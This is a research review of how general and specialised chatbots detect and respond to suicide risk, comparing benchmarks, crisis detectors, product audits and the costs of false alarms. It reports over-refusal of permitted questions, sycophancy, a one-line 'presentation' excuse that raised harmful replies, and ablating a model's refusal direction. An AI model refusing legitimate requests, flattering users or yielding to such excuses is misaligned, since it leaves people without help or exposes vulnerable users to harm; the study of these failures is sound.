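Almost all of this evidence comes from conversations in which a language model plays the person in crisis. This puts no real person at risk, and it lets researchers test dozens of models with the same simulated user and compare the replies. Real conversations don't allow that comparison because no two are the same. The method works only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one and an automated judge scores the conversation as a clinician would.

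VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, and its developers have examined both assumptions. A language model plays users who differ in their level of suicide risk and in how they disclose it. A second model judges the chatbot's replies against a rubric based on clinical practice, and the software combines the results into a report card. Bentley, a psychologist at the mental health company Spring Health, led a study of the test's validity and reliability, using a large set of simulated conversations and ratings from clinicians (Bentley, 2026).

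The evidence is stronger for VERA-MH's scoring than for its simulated users. Ratings were stable across different judge models and repeated evaluations, and the study supports the test's reliability. But clinicians gave mixed ratings to the realism of the simulated users and to how well the conversations reflected the intended level of suicide risk and style of disclosure. The second problem is more serious for measuring recognition, because if a clinician can't see the intended high risk in a simulated user's messages, a chatbot that misses it may lose marks for the simulator's mistake. The results concern an earlier version of VERA-MH, so the current one may do better.

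To help Transluce make its simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats over a set period and shared anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. This probably made the users' language and habits more lifelike, but the results still don't estimate everyday failure rates, because Transluce designed many of its 157 users as difficult edge cases. Estimating those rates requires real conversations, which companies seldom share, although one team has audited 20,000 of them. Simulated users also can't show whether a reply led someone to ring a friend or tell nobody.

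Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model handles 100 test conversations without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would fail about 30,000 of the million or so people who show signs of suicidal intent on ChatGPT each week.

The tests also use different measures. Anthropic's 60% is the share of conversations without any inappropriate behaviour, Scale AI's 35% is the share without a referral, and Transluce reports a separate rate for each behaviour. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the lack of a common list of crisis types and of labelled examples has held back this research, and they drew up their six categories to help fill that gap. A shared list would make results easier to compare if it also included psychosis and mania.

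Most of these tests also concentrate on people in trouble, so they measure missed crises much better than false alarms. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on a broader benchmark, which includes everyday stress and difficult relationships.

Anthropic checks for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused only 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. But those requests were single messages, and a model can overreact without refusing. We still don't know how the prompt that raised the pass rate to 94% affects long, harmless conversations, such as one with a novelist who is 40 messages into a book about a suicide.

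## Do specialised models do better than a general model that reads the context?

Anthropic raised Claude's score on long conversations by giving a general model better instructions. A company could instead use a specialised model, built for mental health, to detect crises in place of a general safety filter or to write replies in place of the general model. A whole mental health app, with its own banners, rules and sometimes staff, could also replace ChatGPT or Claude. A good result in one of these three roles is only weak evidence about the other two.

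### Detecting a crisis

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for psychiatric crises built by Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company. The detector first checks whether a message shows a crisis and then identifies the kind. It covers suicide, self-harm, psychosis, violence, substance misuse, eating disorders, abuse and neglect. The paper compares it with two general safety filters, one from OpenAI and one from the chip maker NVIDIA.

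They used two sets of messages labelled by clinicians, and half the messages in each set were crises. Verily's own set had 1,800 messages written by language models. The other had 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA collection on suicide and self-harm.

| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's set | Specificity, Verily's set | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's set | Specificity, NVIDIA's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
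| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

OpenAI's filter caught only 41.9% of the crisis messages in Verily's set, partly because it has no category for some of the crises included. For certain kinds of crisis, it caught fewer than one message in ten. On suicide and self-harm, which it does cover, the gap between it and the specialised model shrinks to ten percentage points. The specialised model still has a real advantage there, missing about 2% of cases compared with 12% for OpenAI's filter.

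The specificity of 99.2% comes from an easy test. The harmless messages in Verily's set were about appointments, insurance, lab results and diet, which few systems would mistake for a crisis. On NVIDIA's harder messages, the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless message in seven. Using the error rates from Verily's set, Nelson and colleagues project that about 72% of the filter's flags would be right if 2% of messages were crises, and they conclude that a person has to check the flags. With the error rates from NVIDIA's set, the same formula gives about 12%.

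The test also contained few subtle messages. About 91% of Verily's crisis messages stated the danger outright, and each message came without a surrounding conversation. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own equity in it, including both clinicians who labelled Verily's dataset.

Verily's filter is itself a GPT-type language model with detailed clinical instructions, so the study mostly shows that such a model beats filters built for broader purposes. The study's biggest gap is that it did not test a leading general model with the same instructions, or check what an ordinary assistant would have noticed while replying.

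*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It tested six general models and six trained for mental health or medicine, and the general models did better. The mental health models were consistently worse at identifying crises, judging their severity and deciding when to escalate, and the specialised models tended to underrate severity. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, was the most accurate at naming the type of crisis, and GPT-5.1 was best at severity and escalation. Most models of both kinds often labelled violent thoughts as no crisis.

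The specialised models were research models, and most were much less capable overall than GPT-5.1, so this doesn't prove that training on therapy data harms recognition.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron, one of the medical models, did far better than the 8-billion-parameter version, so size matters. A cleaner experiment would test one model before and after specialised training. GPT-4.1 scored the escalation answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. The specialised models' one advantage was that their supportive replies deteriorated less when the researchers garbled the user's text.

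### Writing the reply

Slingshot AI sells Ash, a chatbot whose model was trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and then on experts' annotations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash with six general models. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot.

The researchers' most informative comparison used prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. They sent each prompt 100 times, then sent a follow-up claiming the request was for a presentation. A language model judged a reply harmful if it could enable dangerous behaviour or presented that behaviour as normal or good.

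| Model | Harmful replies, suicide and self-harm | The same, after the presentation excuse | Harmful replies, eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.4% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 10.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 12.0% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 58.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0% | 23.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0% | 54.0% | 58.0% |

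Ash did best in every column, though its lead over Gemini on suicide and self-harm nearly disappeared when the request included a one-line excuse. On substance use, DeepSeek V3 gave fewer harmful replies than Ash (4.1% against 9.9%). There were only ten prompts on each subject, each repeated 100 times. Because the repeats are not new prompts, the paper's very small p-values overstate how well the results would apply to new requests. All the models also ran without a system prompt or product safeguards, so the test leaves out much of what a ChatGPT or Gemini user would encounter.

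Another test in the same paper shows that Ash's caution may keep it from answering low-risk questions. The researchers asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk, and counted how often each model answered directly. Ash did so 11.3% of the time on average, GPT-5 54.4% and GPT-5.1 67.6%. On the riskiest questions, where a low rate is good, most of the general models were also at or near zero. But on very low-risk questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, the three GPT models always answered directly, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. Ash answered medium-risk questions directly more often (18.3%).

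Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this could be indiscriminate avoidance. Asking why someone wants a statistic is defensible in a therapy app, but in a general assistant it would fail a nurse who needs the figure for a lecture. A company therefore could not simply replace its own model with Ash's.

Every model scored close to 100% on the paper's two other tests, one of plainly unsafe requests and one of attempts to persuade the model over several messages, so neither test distinguished between them.

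### How much room is left above the best general models?

Two newer benchmarks include no specialised models, but they show how well one would have to score to beat the best general models. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) ran 33 general models in 125 configurations through the same 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns. The conversations involved suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse, several of these, or none of them. The best configurations scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk, with Claude Fable 5 highest at 96.1, and the worst scored 52.4.

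Nearly all the configurations did well on clinical judgement, where the average was 99.8. They differed in how well they explored risk through questions about how immediate the danger was, what made it worse and what protected the person. Scores for this averaged 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. A weaker model's replies could sound warm throughout but include none of the questions needed to find out how much danger someone was in.

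Telling a general model to behave like a therapist did not reliably fix this. Across 61 matched pairs, a therapeutic prompt raised the risk score in 24 and lowered it in 37, and the average change was 0.11 points. The prompt helped some weak models a lot, and a small IBM model gained almost 18 points. More reasoning before each reply did not improve scores on average either.

There are reasons for some caution about these scores. GPT-4o both played the patients and judged the conversations, though its judgements matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. The team checked the realism of its simulated patients against real conversations, but only ones in which nobody was at risk. The team also ran the models through APIs, not in consumer apps. Two authors list the British company Kivira Health as their affiliation.

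In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for general models. They scored 20 models on the 610 conversations about mental health in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by doctors. The top five models came from four American and Chinese companies, including xAI, and were statistically tied at 61 to 63% of the available points.

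Claude Fable 5, which led on risk in K-Bench, came sixth. The two tests measure different things, since only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, and the largest group was about mental health around pregnancy and birth.

Newer models did not score higher than older ones here. Claude Fable 5 scored below Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 below Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly below GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in ten conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients, and Claude Fable 5 refused in three.

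### Whole products

Slingshot also audited Ash as its customers use it, which is much rarer than testing on a benchmark. In the app, a separate classifier screens the user's messages alongside the conversational model. Its first part flags messages broadly, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If the check confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

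The researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data, and had another language model look for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The reported end-to-end miss rate was 0.38%.

1. The judging model flagged 800 conversations.
2. Ash's classifier had already caught 456 of them.
3. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80.
4. Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, which left three misses, all involving self-harm.
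5. Three divided by 800 is 0.38%.

The 800 conversations include 264 in which clinicians found no such risk, which makes the rate look lower. The paper's methods section defines the rate as a share of confirmed cases. Three of the 80 confirmed cases is 3.8%. If all 456 cases the classifier caught were also real, the rate would be about 0.6%. The true rate for the cases the judge found is between these two figures, so it is still low.

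A miss that the judging model overlooked would not appear in any of these figures. To check for such misses, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. From this, Slingshot derives an upper limit of 0.5% for misses, but that is a share of all conversations, most of which contained nothing to miss. Among conversations with a risk, six out of six is compatible with a miss rate as high as 46%.

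The audit is good evidence that Ash seldom leaves a suicidal user without a helpline number. It does not cover psychosis or mania, or measure whether the conversations went well. No company has published the same audit of a general assistant, so we can't say which product misses more of these users.

Chatbots meant for mental health care don't necessarily respond well to suicidal users. In 2025 Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, of Wroclaw Medical University in Poland, sent increasingly serious suicidal messages to 29 chatbots, 24 of them meant for mental health care and five general. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), the researchers rated 15 as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate. One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" by praising the user's determination and asking about their plans.

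Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for the wrong country, and Science in Poland reports that wrong numbers were the most common error. A company can fix this without making its chatbot better at recognising a crisis. ChatGPT and Gemini were also tested and did not reach the adequate standard either, so the test is evidence against specialised apps as a class, but it doesn't show that general ones do better.

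*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* found similarly uneven responses. All the therapy chatbots tested urged a user with passive suicidal thoughts to contact someone, but none consistently recommended a professional to a user too depressed to get out of bed. One chatbot showed advertisements based on what the user had said.

### Do patients get better?

None of these tests shows whether anyone was helped. Scienceline cites a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* in which using a chatbot reduced symptoms of major depression and generalised anxiety. That is encouraging for treatment, but as with stepped care, relieving depression over weeks is a different task from keeping someone safe during a crisis.

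Researchers have also run a pilot randomised trial of Jaspr Health in emergency departments. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, lists it among the purpose-built platforms in clinical use. Emergency department patients have staff nearby, unlike a person typing at home. Stamatis and colleagues say only that early findings on Ash suggest less distress in some contexts, and they call for rigorous outcome studies. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a specialised chatbot or a general assistant and count later suicide attempts. They would need a great many participants, and the trial would be hard to run ethically.

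### Which results are out of date?

Most of the comparisons that favour specialists use general models that their makers have since replaced. The test of 29 chatbots dates from 2025. OpenAI's filter in the Verily study is built on GPT-4o, and the newest OpenAI model in Slingshot's comparison is GPT-5.2. Newer models did much better in the Transluce tests that Axios reported, so GPT-5.1's 44% is not a reliable guide to how general models perform now.

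The evidence against specialised models is also out of date. Those that lost to GPT-5.1 were mostly small, and a company starting today could train a much stronger one. The finding that performance varies by task and does not rise steadily with each release still applies. A developer therefore has to rerun the comparison for each new model, and nobody has yet published a comparison between a current specialised model and the current leading models.

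### Attaching a specialist to a general model

A company can combine a general model with a specialised detector whose flag changes how the general model replies. OpenAI's router is similar, but it moves sensitive conversations to another model.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested what the flag should contain. They took posts about suicide or self-harm from three datasets, including 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and gave them to seven general models and one medical model. Each model replied under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing the risk in it, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, and with both labels and protocol. For each of three levels of concern, the protocol set out how to acknowledge what the person had said, check their immediate safety and point them to support. A language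 model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving wrong information.

Labels alone made the models more willing to engage but did not make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one fault rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. On posts from X, the share of Gemma 3 27B's replies with wrong information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Mistakes in such replies included irrelevant support services and unnecessary advice to escalate.

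The protocol alone significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With labels added, it did so in all 24, and only 1.9 to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts still had a fault. Most of the benefit came from the protocol's instructions on what to do rather than from the labels identifying users at risk.

Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models to find out why some refuse to engage with suicidal people. They averaged a model's internal activity while it read harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

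refusal direction = mean activity (harmful requests) − mean activity (harmless requests)

None of those requests concerned suicide, yet activity along this direction predicted which suicidal posts two of the models would refuse. When the researchers removed the direction from those models, refusals fell sharply, but the share of faulty replies rose in five of six comparisons. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 34% to almost none, while its faulty replies rose from 48% to 72%. These models seem to treat suicidal posts partly as forbidden requests, and stopping the refusals alone did not give better replies.

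This result has limits. The eight models were mostly small, and K-Bench found that small and weak models gain most from extra instructions. The labels for the Reddit posts named themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, so a plainer warning might work better. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a model that follows the protocol may naturally do well on the list. Every post concerned suicide or self-harm, so the study cannot show how the protocol would affect ordinary conversations, such as one about a spreadsheet.

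That last gap is a good reason to have a detector. The company can leave the protocol out of ordinary chats and insert it when the detector flags a chat. A specialised model can also advise the chatbot on how to respond. *EmoAgent* (2025) describes a safeguard with four components. One watches for distress, one looks for distorted thinking, one suggests where to take the conversation, and the fourth condenses their output into guidance for the chatbot.

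A system should not rely on the detector alone, though. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for the strength of suicidal thoughts. When later messages used only the code, the classifier did not flag them, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. In total, the conversational model caught most of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, though the others were less striking. Slingshot does not report how many of the classifier's 456 catches the conversational model would have missed by itself, so the audit doesn't show which is better at detecting risk. It does show that they make different mistakes, so it is worth having both.

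### Where the users are

The best argument for specialised products is the setting they're used in, rather than the model itself. Vowels and colleagues point out that therapists and services can start emergency procedures, arrange a handover and follow up, while a general chatbot usually can't confirm who or where the user is. In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, Piotrowski imagines patients talking to a chatbot between sessions while their therapist receives summaries and alerts, though he says the idea still needs research. People who open a therapy app also expect questions about their mood.

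But a specialised app helps only the people who open it. Sophie Rottenberg had a human therapist and still told ChatGPT things she told nobody else. Someone who has spent two hours explaining his situation to a general assistant would have to start again elsewhere, when he has the least energy to do so. General assistants will keep receiving messages from people in crisis however good specialised models become, so they will have to respond in some way.

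Moving a specialised detector into a general assistant also changes how often its flags are right. In the random sample from Ash, about 1% of conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 6 of the 11 conversations that the judging model flagged were real cases. Suppose the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screened a population in which only 0.15% were in crisis, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of its weekly users who show explicit suicidal signs. About 15% of its flags would then be right. This is only a rough guide, because the 1% is a share of conversations and the 0.15% is a share of users. A company that buys a detector with excellent results from a therapy app would still have to test it on the everyday conversations of a general assistant, such as those about recipes, homework and crime novels.

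## What does a false alarm cost, and how sure must an assistant be before it acts?

How much a false alarm harms someone such as a novelist depends on how the assistant responds, and researchers know much more about the harm from some responses than from others. Researchers have interviewed people who were shown crisis messages by chatbots, journalists have obtained records from schools that monitor pupils' writing, and three economists have followed people whom doctors detained in hospital. Little of this work separates false alarms from true ones, so much of it shows how being treated as a crisis case harms people, whether or not they are in crisis.

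### Users who feel dismissed

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. They defined a refusal as any reply that declined to engage or steered the user elsewhere. One interviewee had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though he could manage a couple when he was young. It replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. Another user moved to Gemini after ChatGPT turned her away. A third was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help.

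The survey suggests that refusals do little harm on average. Participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The mean was 3.49 for the first few hours and 4.07 for the longer term, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Tang and colleagues took the examples mostly from online complaints, so the ratings were probably lower than they would have been for a representative sample. But only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves, and an average near neutral can hide a few very bad reactions.

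*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes "abrupt refusal secondary harm", in which a scripted referral can leave a distressed person more isolated and so raise the physical danger it was meant to reduce. Its evidence is users' descriptions of these moments as "arbitrary" or "unsettling", which make the distress believable but don't show that anyone came to physical harm. If the account is right, scripted referrals can harm people who really are in crisis as well as those flagged by mistake.

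Most people do not seem to mind being offered help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89% of them, and most of those people approved. Respondents objected far more to generic or repetitive replies. About 81% had received such replies, and 64% of that group said a chatbot should not give them. People who received more of them also reported more bad outcomes (a correlation of 0.37), even after the researchers adjusted for distress and suicidal thoughts. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that the replies caused the outcomes.

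A user who feels misjudged may also say less next time. One professional told Tang and colleagues that clients often become upset when she has to report their suicidal intent, and may decide to tell her nothing more in case she calls the police again. She can try to repair the relationship in later sessions, but a chatbot user can close the window. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% of participants had turned to a chatbot partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. An assistant that alerted the authorities would cause what these users were trying to avoid. A false alarm may do the most harm by making users confide less, because that hides later crises from the assistant too. Neither study measured how many users react this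 way.

### The reaction to ChatGPT's routing

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Many users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, noticed and protested. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" and said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who did not ask could therefore see the replies change in character without knowing why.

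*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases complaints from Reddit. One user said new safety updates were blocking conversations they had been having safely for months. Another said ChatGPT ignored their choice of model, ruined their workflow and then lectured them, though this complaint may not be about safety routing.

Routing was a secondary complaint even within the #keep4o movement. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 public X posts with that hashtag, dated from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by subject. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 7.9% were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's configuration. Another 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 14.9% described people's experiences with GPT-4o.

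The posts came from 6,270 accounts that had joined a campaign to keep one model, so they cannot show what share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users minded the routing. They also don't show which users the system had routed by mistake, because a person in crisis might resent the switch as much as a novelist would.

Complaints can change what a company does, which can affect people in crisis. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. He announced a new version with a personality closer to the one people had liked in GPT-4o.

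Anthropic has published figures on a similar trade-off. It took real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been flattering users or encouraging delusions, and had newer models continue them. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic thinks this is probably because it trained Haiku to push back more, then reduced that tendency in Opus after finding that it could feel excessive to users. Making a model less annoying to people who are well may therefore make it less likely to challenge someone who is losing touch with reality. But Opus did very well on another of Anthropic's sycophancy tests, so the trade-off may apply mainly to conversations that have already gone wrong.

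### Monitoring software in schools

American schools have for years used programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices and alert staff, and sometimes the police, to possible self-harm or violence. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their school monitored pupils online.

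The companies seldom publish their error rates, but the Associated Press obtained one district's records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the schools of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". About one alert in three was therefore worth attention, compared with 12.5% in the earlier example of a detector with 99% specificity. School officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

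The harm depended heavily on who received the alert. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke Gaggle had detected in a chat with friends. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment. In another case, Snapchat's detection software flagged a girl's joke about school shootings in a private post, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. Both cases concerned threats to other people rather than suicide, but they show how quickly an automatic alert can lead to an arrest.

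In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, 44% of teachers said the police had contacted at least one student at their school over behaviour flagged by monitoring software, according to the public radio station WHYY. An alert can also expose private information unrelated to any danger. Newsday describes a report from North Carolina that a student's family learned the student was LGBTQ+ because of a Gaggle alert about self-harm.

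The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, warns that students may hesitate to look for help on a school device because they fear being flagged, but it does not estimate how often this happens. Researchers writing in Time add that nobody has documented how many suicidal students the monitoring programs miss, or what happens to students after an alert. It is therefore unclear, even after years of use, whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

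### The load on crisis services

School staff have to read every alert, and in Lawrence nearly 80 a month were non-issues. Crisis lines face the same problem if assistants refer people who do not need them, but no one has reliably measured how many extra contacts chatbots cause.

The load on helplines would depend on how the assistant responds. A helpline notice adds a call only if the user makes one, and few seem to. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and none reported contacting a helpline afterwards. If an assistant connected every flagged user automatically, the detector in the earlier example would produce about seven mistaken contacts for each correct one. Ajmani and colleagues note that the people who answer calls for help are often overworked volunteers.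 That many mistaken calls would make other callers in danger wait longer.

### Police visits and hospital detention

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. A civil rights lawyer told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. The figures do not show how many of the 72 were in danger, and some may be alive because of the alert.

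*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) provides the best evidence on the effects of detention. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, relatives, doctors or police officers can have someone brought to an emergency department, where a physician decides whether to detain the person for up to five days. Detained patients are usually more ill than those released, so comparing the two groups directly would make detention look worse than it is. The paper instead compares patients whose physicians detain people more often with patients whose physicians do so less often. Which physician a patient sees is largely a matter of chance, so these two groups should be similar except that more people in the first were detained.

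This method measures the effect only on people whom some physicians would detain and others would release. They make up about 43% of everyone evaluated, according to the authors' summary in Liberty Street Economics. In the three months after the evaluation, detention raised these patients' probability of dying by suicide or from drugs by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and their probability of being charged with a violent crime by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Employment and earnings also fell, and more people used homeless shelters for the first time in at least a year, which suggests that losing a job or a home is part of the explanation. Detention did not noticeably change whether patients received outpatient care or took their medication afterwards.

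deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the groups differed in how ill they were, that the assumptions behind the method are untrue, and that deaths and violent crimes are too rare in the data to support the conclusion. If stricter physicians did see sicker patients, the study would exaggerate the harm. Chance assignment is meant to rule this out, so the dispute turns largely on how close to chance the assignment was. The authors call their findings preliminary. They are a serious reason for caution about detaining people in doubtful cases, but they do not show that detention harms those whom every physician would detain.

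A novelist reported by mistake would probably fall outside the 43%, because almost any physician who met her would let her go. She would still have had the police at her door and a trip to an emergency department. An assistant that called the police on weak evidence would also send to emergency departments many distressed people whose danger was unclear, the group in which Emanuel and colleagues found harm.

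Even a milder response, such as giving the number of a crisis line, can carry some of this risk. Tang and colleagues point out that an American crisis line may trace a caller's location and send the police if the danger seems imminent. One of their interviewees avoided 988 for this reason. She may see the number as the first step towards a police visit, even if a developer thinks it harmless.

### What a miss costs

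When an assistant misses a real crisis, the user may die. For a time, Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from the people around her, so ChatGPT had a chance to steer her towards help when they did not. Less dramatic misses are common. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports a survey of young people who consulted a chatbot because they were struggling and felt they needed support. In 41% of cases, the chatbot did not suggest professional help.

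Varadarajan and colleagues found that the people most at risk, whom an assistant most needs to recognise, were also the most likely to report harmful behaviour from chatbots. They asked participants whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these was reported by 44% of those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients. These are recollections, and very unwell people may put their worries to a chatbot in ways that invite such replies.

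Missing a case does not always lead to a death, because most people in crisis survive and many responses would not have changed the outcome. In the American emergency department study, the share of patients who attempted suicide was about five percentage points lower among those who received safety planning and follow-up calls. If the intervention caused that difference, it prevented about one attempt for every 20 at-risk patients who received it. A notice on a screen presumably prevents far fewer. The benefit of acting on a true case is therefore the value of preventing the harm multiplied by the chance that the response prevents it.

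### Why a low refusal rate is not enough

Developers can reply that false alarms have become rare. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused 0.45% of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm. In Anthropic's earlier tests, run without a system prompt, Opus 4.1 and the three 4.5 models refused between zero and 0.075%. These figures are good evidence that Claude seldom turns away a nurse or a historian, but they cover only single messages.

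A refusal rate measures only how often the assistant declines a request. It does not count false alarms where the assistant answers in full but a banner appears beside the answer, a router switches to another model, or a joking conversation turns solemn. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag fiction centred on suicide as well as signs of real suicidal thoughts. Even with a refusal rate of zero, a novelist could therefore see a crisis banner with every chapter she asked for.

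Anthropic's tests on longer conversations check whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing", but a single pass rate combines this with several other requirements. To measure the harm from false alarms, a developer would have to run the same harmless conversations with and without the safeguards. It could then count the unneeded notices, model changes and questions about suicide, and ask people to compare the tone of the replies.

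False alarms can be rare in a product built for mental health. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a pilot in which crisis classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions. Clinicians confirmed that all 76 flags were correct and found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. With samples of this size, up to about 4% of flags could still be wrong, and the classifiers could be missing as many as one crisis in five. People also came to this product to talk about their mental health, so the classifiers saw few crime novels or history essays that could be mistaken for a crisis.

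### Deriving the threshold

A simple calculation can combine the two kinds of cost. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user is in crisis, C the cost of acting when the user is not, and p the probability that the user is in crisis. B and C are both measured against doing nothing, in the same units. Acting is worthwhile on average if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

pB > (1 − p)C

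Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so setting the threshold means deciding how many irritations one successful intervention is worth, without putting an absolute value on a life or an irritation. The table gives the threshold for three illustrative ratios. It compares each threshold with the share of flags that were right, which was 12.5% in the earlier example and about 70% among flagged users who then said yes to a direct question about suicide.

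| Response | C to B | Act if the probability exceeds | At 12.5% | At about 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gentler tone and a direct question | 1 to 99 | 1% | Act | Act |
| Withholding some help | 1 to 3 | 25% | Do not act | Act |
| Calling the police | 4 to 1 | 80% | Do not act | Do not act |

The last ratio treats a mistaken police visit as four times as harmful as a justified one is helpful. It is this high because even a justified visit often fails to prevent any harm, and it can frighten or injure the person it is meant to protect. Someone who thinks police visits work well would choose a lower ratio. At 1 to 1, the threshold would be 50%, and a yes to the direct question would justify the call.

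When 12.5% of a detector's flags are correct, it raises seven false alarms for each real case. Responding to every flag is then worthwhile only if the benefit to one person in crisis outweighs the harm of disturbing seven people who are not. Suppose a notice saves one life for every 10,000 people in crisis who see it. The detector would also show it to 70,000 people who are not in crisis. Most of us would accept that many brief annoyances to save a life, but few would accept that many needless police visits.

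The calculation supports mild responses on weak evidence and intrusive ones only on strong evidence. It also supports asking the user a question before doing anything drastic, since the answer can raise the probability of a crisis past the higher threshold. Nearly all the triage errors that Weilnhammer and colleagues found overstated the urgency. For an assistant, overstating urgency is the better error if it leads to a kind question, but not if it leads to a trip to an emergency department.

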